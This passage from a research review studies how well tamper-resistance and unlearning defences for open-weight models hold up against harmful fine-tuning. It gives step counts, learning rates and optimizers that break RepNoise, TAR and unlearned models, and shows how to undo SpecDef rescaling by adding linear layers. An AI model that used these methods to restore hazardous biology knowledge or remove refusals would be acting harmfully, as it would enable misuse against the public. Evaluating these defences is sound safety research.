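Below that level, rescaling usually made harmful fine-tuning faster. The table shows AdamW attacks at the lowest learning rate, 0.000001, on the undefended Llama and on RepNoise. SpecDef was applied to five randomly chosen layers.

| Multiplier α | Undefended: steps | Harmful at the end | RepNoise: steps | Harmful at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 293 | 62% | over 2,597 | 10% |
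| 1,000 | 33 | 67%, some runs collapsed | 40 | 71% |
| 2,500 | 20 | 65%, some runs collapsed | 23 | 64% |
| 5,000 | 13 | 63%, some runs collapsed | 20 | 64%, some runs collapsed |
| 10,000 | 13 | 62%, some runs collapsed | 16 | 58%, all runs collapsed |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 4%, all runs collapsed | 10 | 1%, all runs collapsed |

*Means over three runs. A run collapsed if the model's perplexity on ordinary text doubled.*

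With α at 1,000, RepNoise broke after about 40 steps instead of lasting 2,597, and none of the three attacked models collapsed. Only the scale of the weights had changed. The released model gave the same answers as before, and the attacker used the same data, optimizer and learning rate. The fastest attack in the earlier sweep of learning rates took 63 steps. Rosati and colleagues suggest that RepNoise did worse because it works by reducing curvature, and SpecDef raises the curvature again.

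With the same multiplier of 1,000, however, the TAR runs stopped after 43 steps on average. Only 40% of answers were harmful, and at least one model collapsed. The effect of a multiplier therefore depends on the defence already in the weights, even when both defences start from similar Llama models.

The attack speeds up because raising the curvature this way also makes the gradient larger. At (10, 0.1), the gradient of the attacker's loss has length 10, compared with 1.4 at (1, 1). Nguyen and colleagues warn about this case, in which large harmful gradients offset the high curvature. Adam rescales the gradients but cannot entirely remove the attacker's advantage, as the last row of the two-weight table shows.

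The same rise and fall appears with other models and optimizers. A LoRA attack on GPT-OSS-20B took 580 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. After rescaling by 1,000, it took about 16 steps, although at least one run collapsed. After rescaling by 10,000, every run collapsed. Muon, an optimizer that evens out the size of its updates across directions, took 316 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005 to restore knowledge of hazardous biology to a Llama model that had unlearned it. It took 140 steps on average after rescaling by 1,000, and the model collapsed after rescaling by 10,000.

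In image models, a moderate multiplier can fail against an attacker who trains at a low learning rate. Rosati and colleagues took a version of Stable Diffusion from which earlier researchers had erased Van Gogh's style, rescaled it by 10,000, and fine-tuned it on images in that style. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the resulting images were about 11% less similar to the reference images than those from an undefended model, by one common measure. At 0.000001, the difference was 0.4%. IMMA, an older defence for image models, showed the reverse pattern, with a difference of 12% at 0.00001 and under 1% at 0.001. Which defence looks stronger therefore depends on the learning rate.

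An attacker using Newton's method could in theory avoid the effects of rescaling, because the method divides each step by the exact curvature and so takes the same path however the weights are rescaled. Practical optimizers only estimate curvature. Sophia, which estimates it separately for each weight, caused a Llama rescaled by 1,000 to collapse at every learning rate tested. But it broke unlearned models without SpecDef, trained with RepNoise, NPO and RMU, within about 60 steps at a learning rate of 0.000005.

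### A multiplier of ten against older defences

Rosati and colleagues rescaled 20 layers of each model by a factor of only 10 and repeated the relearning attack on hazardous biology. This much smaller change broke several unlearning methods at a learning rate they had previously resisted. The attack probably used a learning rate of 0.000001, because the unscaled results match those at that rate in the main sweep. The last two columns come from the main sweep and show the results when the attacker raised the learning rate instead of rescaling the weights.

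| Model | No rescaling | Rescaled by 10 | Rate 0.000005, no rescaling | Rate 0.00001, no rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 100 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| RMU | over 510 | 23 | 40 | 30 |
| RepNoise | over 510 | 26 | 40 | 30 |
| NPO with SAM | over 510 | 70 | 73 | 43 |
| NPO | over 510 | 73 | 66 | 40 |
| TAR | over 510 | 70, some runs collapsed | 126 | 66 |
| GradDiff | over 510 | 196 | over 223 | 70 |

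*Mean steps until accuracy exceeded 60%. The model without unlearning was Llama-3-8B in the rescaling test and Llama-3.1-8B in the sweep.*

The SAM result bears most directly on flatness. At the lowest rate, the SAM version of NPO had relearned less than plain NPO. Rescaling the weights removed this advantage against the weak attack, even though it left every answer the same. The two models then broke after 70 and 73 steps, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs.

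Rosati and colleagues read these results as evidence that the older defences rely on locally flat directions, which the rescaling sharpens. That fits RepNoise's stalled gradients, but a simpler explanation may be that rescaling by 10 acted mostly as a higher learning rate. The model without unlearning also broke five times sooner after rescaling, and raising the learning rate five or ten times broke every defence in about as many steps as rescaling did. To show that flat directions were responsible, researchers would need to measure the curvature before and after rescaling and find that attacks on the defended models sped up more than a higher learning rate alone can explain.

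### What it costs to undo

An attacker who knows about SpecDef can easily reverse it. No activation function separates the inflated matrix from the layer that compensates for it, so multiplying the two gives back the original matrix. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and did not try to hide the extra layers, because they prove that hiding them would not be enough.

Their theorem concerns the largest singular value M among the network's n weight matrices. An attacker can reduce it to the k-th root of M by adding at most (k − 1)n linear layers, without changing any output. If M is one million, adding two layers for each original one reduces it to 100, because 100 × 100 × 100 is a million. The maximum number of added layers grows linearly with k, and the k needed to reach a given target grows only with the logarithm of M, so if a defender squares M, the attacker needs to double k.

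An unlearned Llama with one rescaled layer collapsed within 10 steps of fine-tuning when α was 100,000, but adding one layer let the attack succeed in 130 steps. The attack needed two added layers and 100 steps when α was one million, and three added layers and 30 steps when α was one billion.

Undoing the defence takes more resources when it stretches every layer, because moderate stretching in each layer multiplies through the network. For SmolLM2-360M, a small model whose refusals normally break within 10 steps, the attacker had to enlarge the defended model about fourfold with α at 100,000, sixfold at one million and tenfold at ten million. In the measured example, the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These demands would deter someone with a single consumer graphics card but not a well-funded group.

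A companion theorem says that, for networks with bounded inputs and well-behaved activations, inflating the weight matrices is the only way to raise the curvature without limit while preserving the outputs. Rosati and colleagues conclude that every defence based on slowing convergence is vulnerable to this attack. That conclusion seems too broad, because RepNoise, TAR and SAM do not inflate the singular values. These stay below about 15 in all the defended models, so the extra layers have nothing to reduce. Those defences fail for other reasons, such as a higher learning rate.

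If two defences leave the same Llama model with nearly the same weight spectrum, an accidental difference in scale probably explains little of the difference in sharpness between the two versions. We can't assume this when comparing a Llama with a Qwen.

### The fastest equivalent weights

A later paper from the same group, on the limits of removing information, explains why sharpness and speed change together. Rosati and colleagues ask whether a model that contains no information about a harmful task must take long to learn it. They measure information as mutual information, which is zero when two things are statistically independent. They use rescaling to argue that the absence of information doesn't guarantee slow learning, and the rescaling part of their argument also applies to sharpness.

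Suppose an invertible matrix A changes the weights from θ to θ′ = Aθ, and the loss is the same at θ′ as at θ for every θ. By the chain rule, the gradient g at θ becomes A⁻ᵀg at θ′, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. An attacker who takes a step of gradient descent from θ′ therefore makes the same change to the model's behaviour as one who starts at θ and takes the step

−ηPg, where P = A⁻¹A⁻ᵀ.

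The matrix P, called a preconditioner, speeds up learning along some directions and slows it along others. Going from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) in the two-weight model multiplies a by 10 and divides b by 10, so P multiplies the gradient by 0.01 for a and by 100 for b. At (1, 1) both weights contribute equally to the change in output, so their combined contribution rises from 1 + 1 to 0.01 + 100, which is the fiftyfold speed-up found above.

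The sharpness depends on the same P. The new Hessian is A⁻ᵀHA⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues as PH. So if rescaling preserves both losses, it changes the attacker's gradient and the curvature of the safety loss through the same matrix. This is a stronger connection than the theories of flatness offer, but it holds only between copies of a model with identical outputs, and only for plain gradient descent on all the rescaled weights.

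An experiment with Pythia-160M, a small language model, shows the relationship almost perfectly. Rosati and colleagues attached a news-topic classifier to the frozen model and set one of the classifier's matrices to zero, so that the released model ignored its input. They multiplied the matrix feeding into the zeroed one by a scale s, then trained only the zeroed matrix. The outputs at release were identical to the last bit for every s, but the scaling multiplies the curvature of any loss computed from them, with respect to the trained matrix, by s².

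| Scale s | Curvature relative to s = 1 | Median steps to 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.063 | 6 |
| 0.125 | 0.016 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 51 |
| 0.03 | 0.0009 | 136 |
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 306 |
| 0.015 | 0.0002 | over 500 |

*All attacks used gradient descent on small batches with a learning rate of 0.1.*

Across these models, the flatter ones almost always withstand more attack steps. But their flatness provides no protection, because dividing the learning rate by s² makes each attack follow exactly the same path as the one at s = 1. The squared slope also shrinks in proportion to s², so it is impossible to tell from these models whether curvature or slope is the better predictor.

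This dependence on scale limits what a developer can guarantee. Consider any measurement that stays the same under a set of rescalings, and suppose that it guarantees at least B steps for every model with a given value. The guarantee must hold for all the rescaled copies, including the one that breaks soonest. Therefore

B ≤ the smallest τ among all the equivalent copies,

where τ is steps-to-break under the stated attack. Rosati and colleagues apply this ceiling to mutual information. They also point out that if an attacker can rescale the model before training, a guarantee against that attacker has to respect the fastest copy within reach.

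### What carries over to sharpness

The ceiling applies directly to adaptive sharpness, because the proof requires only that the measurement stay the same when the weights are rescaled. In the two-weight model, adaptive sharpness is 2 for every pair with ab = 1. At a learning rate of 0.001, one of those pairs, about (31.6, 0.0316), breaks in a single step, while the balanced pair takes 500. An adaptive sharpness of 2 therefore cannot guarantee that breaking the model takes more than one step.

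Ordinary sharpness changes under rescaling, so the ceiling doesn't apply to it in the same way. A low value could in principle support a guarantee against an attacker who never rescales or changes the learning rate. But if the attacker can rescale without it counting as a step, all the equivalent copies of this model take the same number of steps to break. Ordinary sharpness takes every value from 2 upwards among those copies, and no value can guarantee more steps than another, so reporting the flattest copy doesn't strengthen the guarantee.

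Sharpness could still predict resistance without guaranteeing it. If developers never rescale their models on purpose and attackers rarely do, flatter models could last longer on average, and the ceiling does not rule this out. But the ceiling does mean that the correlation could disappear once developers start to optimise the sharpness they report.

The rest of the paper's argument applies only to information. In one example, the output is abX, where a and b are the weights and X is either 1 or −1, and unlearning drives the output to zero. The weights (0, 1) and (0, 0) both make the output exactly zero and reveal nothing about X. An attacker training the output to equal X succeeds in one step from (0, 1) with a learning rate of 1, but makes no progress from (0, 0), where the gradient is zero.

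The two releases have the same information but different sharpness. The largest eigenvalue of the unlearning loss's Hessian is 1 at (0, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), so the flatter release is the one that resists the attack. But changing both of its weights by 0.01 lets the attack succeed in about seven steps, because the attacker's loss curves downward at (0, 0) even though the unlearning loss is flat there.

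### Rescaling two real models

In attention, each head multiplies a query by a key to determine how strongly one word draws on another. Multiplying the query weights by α and dividing the key weights by α leaves the product unchanged. Rosati and colleagues tested this rescaling on BERT-Tiny, a two-layer language model, after unlearning had reduced its ability to recognise two topics of news stories. A copy at the original scale needed 280 steps to recover that ability, while a copy rescaled with α = 32 needed 25.

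The comparison is cleaner than most because both attacks used the same batches of data and each used the best of three learning rates. But both did best at the highest rate, 0.003, so a still higher rate might have broken the original copy sooner. The comparison also comes from a single run. Across three runs of the unlearning, the unscaled models took 252 steps to break on average, with a standard deviation of 67. An elevenfold difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but these runs don't show how much the speed-up would vary.

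For BERT-Tiny, Rosati and colleagues measured how strongly the weights affect the difference between the two topics' scores, by adding up squared gradients over test examples. They did not compute a Hessian, but this sum is closely related to its trace. Rescaling roughly doubled the sum, from 47,000 to 101,000, while the number of attack steps fell by a factor of eleven. If the trace rose by a similar amount, it would correctly predict a faster attack but badly underestimate the speedup.

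Rescaling also changed which of two larger models looked more resistant. Both have 6.9 billion weights and come from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether leaving dangerous biology out of the pretraining data makes a model harder to misuse. Only one of them was pretrained on filtered data. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of each model on biology questions for 293 steps of plain gradient descent, at a single learning rate.

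| Model | α | Median steps to 60% on training questions | Final training accuracy | Final accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

At their original scales, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered model. Rescaling the filtered model by 8 made its training accuracy match the unfiltered model's, and rescaling the unfiltered model by 1/24 made it the slower of the two. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the filtered model's apparent resistance is an artifact of how its weights are scaled.

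The figures support the weaker conclusion that a slow attack on the filtered model is poor evidence that filtering created a barrier, because scale alone can produce a gap of the same size. A fair test under the paper's own ceiling would compare the fastest copy of each model, but the paper reports the unfiltered model only at its original scale and at a slower one. On new questions, the rescaled filtered model still finished six points behind the original unfiltered one. With only 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about five points, so this gap could be chance or a remaining effect of filtering. A sweep of learning rates would also help, since a higher rate might have sped up the attack on the filtered model without any rescaling.

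The Deep Ignorance result is a reason for caution when comparing sharpness between separately trained models. Two models with the same architecture can differ in the balance between their query and key weights. That balance would then partly determine how the models rank, both under an attack at a single learning rate and on any curvature measure that depends on scale.

### Sharpness for harmful data only

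SpecDef makes a model hard to train on anything, which defeats much of the purpose of releasing its weights. Rosati and colleagues suggested inflating only the directions that harmful data use, and cited Zheng and colleagues' work on condition numbers as a possible starting point. Members of the group followed up on this idea in July 2026 with *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety*. Rosati and colleagues say their group's guarantees for such methods hold under specified assumptions about the attack.

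Those assumptions must include the learning rate. Suppose harmful requests use a pair of weights at (100, 0.01), while harmless data use a separate weight with a curvature of 1. At a learning rate of 0.5, harmless training halves its error at every step, while harmful training diverges. The safety loss is very sharp for harmful requests, and a customer who fine-tunes at ordinary rates is well protected from accidents, but an attacker who trains only on harmful data at a rate of 0.0001 breaks the model's safety in one step.

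## Which measurements predict resistance best, and how should sharpness be tested against them?

The strongest predictors reported so far measure which weights the unlearning changed, or how close the suppressed knowledge still lies to the model's output. Their rank correlations with recovery are between 0.7 and 0.8 in size, where 1 means one ranking fully determines the other and 0 means they are unrelated. One of these correlations is doubtful because it doesn't match the scores in the tables of the paper that reports it. None of the studies measured the sharpness of the released models' safety loss, so they can't show whether sharpness would predict recovery better.

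### How far the weights moved

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) studied relearning in image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the images they were supposed to forget. A model retrained this way is the ideal result of unlearning. Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, because a model will usually recognise a typical aeroplane picture even if it wasn't trained on that picture.

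The retrained model recognised just under half of the unusual aeroplanes, and several unlearning methods lowered the original model's accuracy to about the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned each model for ten epochs on only the images it was meant to keep. The retrained model's accuracy on the unusual aeroplanes barely changed, but accuracy rose to nearly 100% for the least resistant methods, which had hidden the information without removing it.

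Two measurements distinguished the more resistant methods: the distance between the original and unlearned weights, and linear mode connectivity, which measures whether accuracy holds up along the straight line between the two sets of weights. If accuracy drops along that line, a barrier separates the models. A barrier separated the original model from the retrained model and from some of the more resistant unlearned models, but not from the least resistant ones.

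Siddiqui and colleagues judged distance a more reliable predictor than the barrier. They trained one model specifically to create a barrier, and its barrier was larger than those of models trained with other unlearning methods. But its weights stayed fairly close to the original model's, and it resisted relearning less well than models whose training pushed the weights away from the original.

They based this on plots and reported no correlation coefficient. They ran the attack at a single learning rate. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images, so general damage may explain part of the resistance. Distance also depends on the scale of the weights. In the two-weight model, moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) covers a distance of about 9 and changes no output, but it makes a fixed attack faster.

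### Which weights moved

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distance Is Not Enough* that where the weights change matters more than how far they move. In each layer, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activation that feeds into it. If an input is active on the forgotten text but inactive on other text, fine-tuning on other text hardly changes the weights attached to that input, so edits to those weights survive. The argument is weaker if the attacker also has the forgotten text.

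Their score, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), gives every weight w two importance values:

F = |w| · x_f / x_r and R = |w| · x_r / x_f.

Here x_f and x_r are the typical sizes of the weight's input on text to forget and text to keep. If D is the list of squared weight changes made by unlearning, then

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where the cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, whatever their lengths.

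Suppose two weights each have size 1. The first has an input of 2 on forgotten text and 1 on other text, and the second has the reverse, so F = (2, 0.5) and R = (0.5, 2). Changing only the first weight gives a FRAG of 0.97 − 0.24 = 0.73. Changing both equally gives a FRAG of 0. Making that equal change ten times as large multiplies the distance by ten but leaves FRAG at 0.

The second cosine keeps FRAG from rewarding damage. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues added random noise to a 14-billion-weight Qwen model until its weights had moved about as far as they do under the team's own unlearning method, forget-retain pruning (FRP), which sets selected weights to zero. The noisy model still answered 56% of hazardous cybersecurity questions correctly, compared with 58% for the original, so it had unlearned almost nothing. Its accuracy fell slightly further after the attack, which would make it look robust.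 Its FRAG, multiplied by 100, was 0.39, compared with 9.2 for FRP. Without the second cosine, the noisy model would have scored higher than FRP.

The main test used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, and two Llama models, one with one billion weights and the other with three billion. The attacker fine-tuned for one epoch on both the forgotten and the retained text. Recovery was the rise in extraction strength, which is high when a model can complete a forgotten answer after seeing a small part of it. The correlations cover 30 unlearned models, drawn from five unlearning methods, three sizes of forget set and both Llama models. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues left out models that had collapsed.

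| Models compared | Weight distance | FRAG |
|---|---|---|
| All 30, as reported | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| 24 without FRP, as reported | −0.10 | −0.74 |
| 24 without FRP, recalculated | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| 18 without any pruning, recalculated | +0.38 | about +0.1 |

*Spearman correlation between each score and recovery. Negative means that models with higher scores recovered less.*

The recalculated rows use the scores and recoveries that the paper lists for each model. They reproduce the reported figure for distance but not for FRAG. The paper rounds its FRAG scores, which leaves some models tied, but even the most favourable ordering of those models gives only −0.38, compared with the reported −0.74. Until someone explains the gap, the reported figure is not a safe estimate of how well FRAG works on other teams' methods.

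FRAG separates pruning from the other methods but barely distinguishes the others from one another, a limitation that Chen, Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge. The last row of the table shows this. GradDiff, NPO and RMU change many weights by small amounts, and their FRAG scores, multiplied by 100, all lie between −0.002 and 0.016. On the same scale, FRP's scores are above 2, and those of selective pruning, an older method, are between 0.2 and 1.6. On the Qwen model, RMU scored below random noise. A developer choosing between NPO with and without SAM would learn little from FRAG scores.

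The ranking also depends on the attack. In a separate set of models, RMU recovered less than NPO at a learning rate of 0.000005 (extraction strength 0.05 versus 0.10). At 0.00001, the rate used for the correlations, RMU reached 0.46 and NPO 0.14. A score that correctly predicted the order of these two models at one rate would be wrong at the other.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues did not test sharpness. Their closest test replaced FRAG's importance values with ones based on the diagonal of the Hessian, which weakened the reported correlation across the 15 smaller models from −0.92 to −0.79. That version measures whether unlearning changed weights to which a loss is sensitive, not how sharply the forget loss curves at the released weights. They also tested the mode connectivity barrier, but it was zero for all 42 models unlearned with GradDiff, NPO, RMU or FRP, so it could not rank them.

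### Paths between unlearned models

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, looked for paths between two unlearned models rather than between the original model and an unlearned one. Along a good path, the loss stays low on retained data and high on forgotten data. They often found such paths, including curved ones between models unlearned with different random seeds.

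Cheng and Amiri averaged the weights of five models from one of these curves, the two end models and three between them, then attacked the result by fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text. It kept its unlearning of hazardous cybersecurity better than a model unlearned with NPO alone. They credit a smoother loss landscape, but report no sharpness value or correlation across models. The averaged model also scored slightly lower on hazardous questions before the attack, 21.5% against 24.1%. A longer attack would be a useful check, because weight averaging lost most of its advantage in Fan and colleagues' tests once the attacker had more text.

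Their other results are evidence against using connectivity as a predictor. Along one smooth path between RMU models, memory of the forgotten news stayed almost constant, while a measure of privacy leakage varied between −100 and +100. Models in the same low-loss region can therefore differ greatly in what an outsider could extract from them. Paths also became smoother with larger models and larger forget sets, but mainly because the unlearning was worse. The largest barrier was 18.5 for a forget set that is hard to unlearn and 10.3 for an easy one, which suggests that barriers reflect how difficult the unlearning was, but not necessarily how long it lasts.

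### Knowledge that remains inside the model

*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the kind of test needed for sharpness. To compute a score called J-Access, the researchers ask the model questions it no longer answers about an author it has been made to forget. They translate the activity of its middle and later layers into words and check whether the author's name is among the ten strongest candidates. A score of 1 means the name is as accessible as in the original model, and 0 means it is as accessible as in a model never trained on the author.

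They scored 398 public models unlearned on TOFU with eight methods, then attacked a selection of them. They trained each selected model on questions about some of the forgotten authors and tested it on questions about others. They recorded the first step at which the average probability of a correct answer reached half its original level, censored at the end of the attack. J-Access had a Spearman correlation of −0.70 with the number of steps, so models with more accessible knowledge tended to recover sooner.

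Song and colleagues also calculated the correlation within each unlearning method, and again after controlling for how well each model had forgotten and how useful it remained. These checks matter because scores differ widely between methods, with a median of 0 for NPO and 1 for a method that trains the model to reply "I don't know". The score did not predict which individual facts would return.

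Training models to minimise J-Access directly lowered the score, but the models recovered more knowledge after an attack than before, apparently because the training had made the knowledge harder for J-Access to detect. A sharpness score that developers optimise could fail in the same way.

Results for a different internal score show why a predictor of resistance to fine-tuning has to be tested with fine-tuning attacks. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's activity on questions that name a concept with its activity on versions with the name removed. The differences point in similar directions when the model knows the concept and scatter when it doesn't. Across 44 or 45 unlearned models, more scatter went with less recovery of the unlearned concept when the attacker put examples in the prompt (a correlation of −0.51). But the direction of the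 relationship changed with the type of attack. None of the four attacks changed the weights, so these results provide little evidence about fine-tuning.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* provides the one indirect comparison with flatness. It tested SAM against its own method, which changes the minor components of a model's activity. SAM's gains varied across settings, and the paper's method gave larger and more reliable ones. Because this test compared two training methods, a sharpness score could still predict resistance among models trained without SAM.

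### Why two earlier studies of flatness disagreed

Researchers have spent years testing whether sharpness predicts how well a model handles new data. Two of the more careful studies reached opposite conclusions.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, studied image classifiers trained to resist tiny, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs. The robust loss is the loss on such altered images. They added random noise to the weights, in proportion to the size of each layer, and measured the average rise in robust loss. Across many training methods, this rise had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the robust loss on test images, so flatter models tended to be more robust.

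The correlation depended heavily on how sharpness was measured. Using the worst weight change instead of random ones lowered the Pearson correlation to 0.54. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian didn't correlate with robustness at all. In one model, this eigenvalue was 1,990, and rescaling the weights changed it to 505 or 7,936 without affecting robustness.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found little evidence that sharper models have higher test error when the models are larger, even with adaptive sharpness. Among 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. They also tested 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed. On one set of unusual sentences, the copies' error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, but no correlation with sharpness exceeded 0.04.

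The studies disagree partly because they tried to predict different things. Stutz and colleagues compared a model's robust loss with its sharpness, measured as the rise in that same loss. Many of their models had overfitted and were confidently wrong on altered images, so their robust loss was well above that of random guessing. Making such a model less confident lowers its loss and probably its sharpness too. The rank correlation across the 19 configurations in their results table is about 0.7 when the outcome is the robust error rate, which ignores confidence. That is weaker than 0.87 but still substantial, so confidence can't be the whole explanation.

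The models also differed in other ways. In the experiments by Stutz and colleagues, overfitting raised both sharpness and robust loss. Andriushchenko and colleagues varied settings, such as the learning rate, that changed sharpness whether or not they changed test error. They trained 200 small image networks of one type and found that sharpness tracked test error well among networks with the same data augmentation. But when they pooled the groups, the correlation was only 0.30 for one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 for another.

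Harmful fine-tuning looks more like the harder case, because steps-to-break depends on much more than the safety loss.

### How pooling can create a correlation

Pooling can also produce a correlation that doesn't exist within any group. In an invented example, a team applies four defences to each of two base models, then measures the sharpness of the safety loss and the steps-to-break.

| Defence | Base model A: sharpness | Base model A: steps | Base model B: sharpness | Base model B: steps |
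|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 220 | 11 | 40 |
| 2 | 2 | 260 | 12 | 80 |
| 3 | 3 | 200 | 13 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 240 | 14 | 60 |

Across all eight models, the Spearman correlation between sharpness and steps is −0.76, almost as strong as the figure reported for FRAG, but within each base model it is zero. The whole correlation comes from base model A being both flatter and harder to break, perhaps because of its pretraining. A developer who has already chosen model A and picks its flattest defence gets 220 steps, slightly fewer than the average of 230.

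The 30 models behind the FRAG correlation have a similar structure, with pruning methods in one group and the rest in the other.

### A test for sharpness

A useful test could take four base models of similar size from different families, apply eight defences to each, including ordinary safety training, and train each combination with three random seeds, giving 96 models. If the models were independent, a measured correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with true values from about 0.3 to 0.6, compared with 0.2 to 0.7 for 30 models. Models that share a base or defence are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty would be larger. Refusals and unlearning need separate sets of models because their safety losses differ.

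Before any attack, the team would measure each model in several ways:

- the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the safety loss's Hessian
- the rise in the safety loss under random and worst-case weight changes, at several radii and with and without scaling by the size of each weight
- the distance along the attacker's first update at which the safety loss rises by a set amount
- the same quantities for the attacker's loss
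- the rival scores: weight distance, FRAG and, for unlearning, J-Access.

The comparison should also include VISAGE, because papers on refusals already use it as their flatness score. Andriushchenko and colleagues divide a model's outputs by their spread before computing sharpness, to reduce the effect of confidence. Repeating the sharpness measurements with that correction would show whether a flat refusal loss reflects anything more than the model's confidence in refusing.

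The outcome should be the number of steps the fastest attack needs to make the model harmful while leaving it working. For every model, the team would try at least five learning rates, with LoRA and with all the weights trainable, and check harmfulness every few steps. Taking the fastest of many noisy runs would favour lucky ones, so the team should choose the best settings with one set of random seeds and count the steps with another.

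Some models will survive every attack, but a rank correlation can still include them if it counts only pairs whose order is certain. Suppose model P breaks after 40 steps, Q breaks after 120, and R and S are both still unbroken at 510. We know the order of every pair except R and S, so five of the six pairs count. If sharpness ranks the models P, R, Q, S from sharpest to flattest, the flatter model lasts longer in four of those five pairs, which gives a score of 0.8. Guessing would give 0.5 on average. The main result should compare only pairs that share a base model, to avoid the problem in the invented example.

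The analysis also has to separate sharpness from simpler explanations, such as a low starting loss, a small gradient or weights that have moved a long way. A partial correlation does this for one variable z at a time:

r(x, y given z) = [r(x, y) − r(x, z) · r(y, z)] / √{[1 − r(x, z)²] · [1 − r(y, z)²]}.

Suppose sharpness has a correlation of −0.6 with steps-to-break, and the starting safety loss has a correlation of 0.7 with sharpness and −0.8 with steps-to-break. The partial correlation between sharpness and steps-to-break, controlling for the starting loss, is then only −0.09. Sharpness would add almost nothing to a prediction based on the starting loss, which can be computed with a single pass over the refusal data.

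If a defence works by making the gradient smaller, controlling for gradient size removes the effect under study. The team should therefore report results with and without that control.

As a further check, the team would rescale some of the defended models without changing their outputs and see whether the ranking of defences by sharpness stays the same. The rescaled copies shouldn't count as extra models, because they could create a strong correlation that has nothing to do with the defences. If an attacker could also rescale the weights, the relevant number for each model is that of the copy that harmful fine-tuning breaks fastest.

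Finally, the measure has to predict resistance for defences that weren't used to choose it. With so many measures, radii and layers, one of them will fit 96 models by chance. The team could select a measure using six defences and test it on the other two, rotating which two it holds out, and do the same with base models. The results on J-Access suggest a harder test, which is to train a new defence to minimise the chosen sharpness measure and see whether the defence lasts as long as its score predicts.

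A smaller study could start sooner, because the 398 unlearned TOFU models are already public and Song and colleagues have published a way to count steps-to-recover on them. The study would measure the sharpness of each model's forget loss and compare it directly with J-Access within each unlearning method. It would cover only invented authors, and the attacks would still need a range of learning rates.
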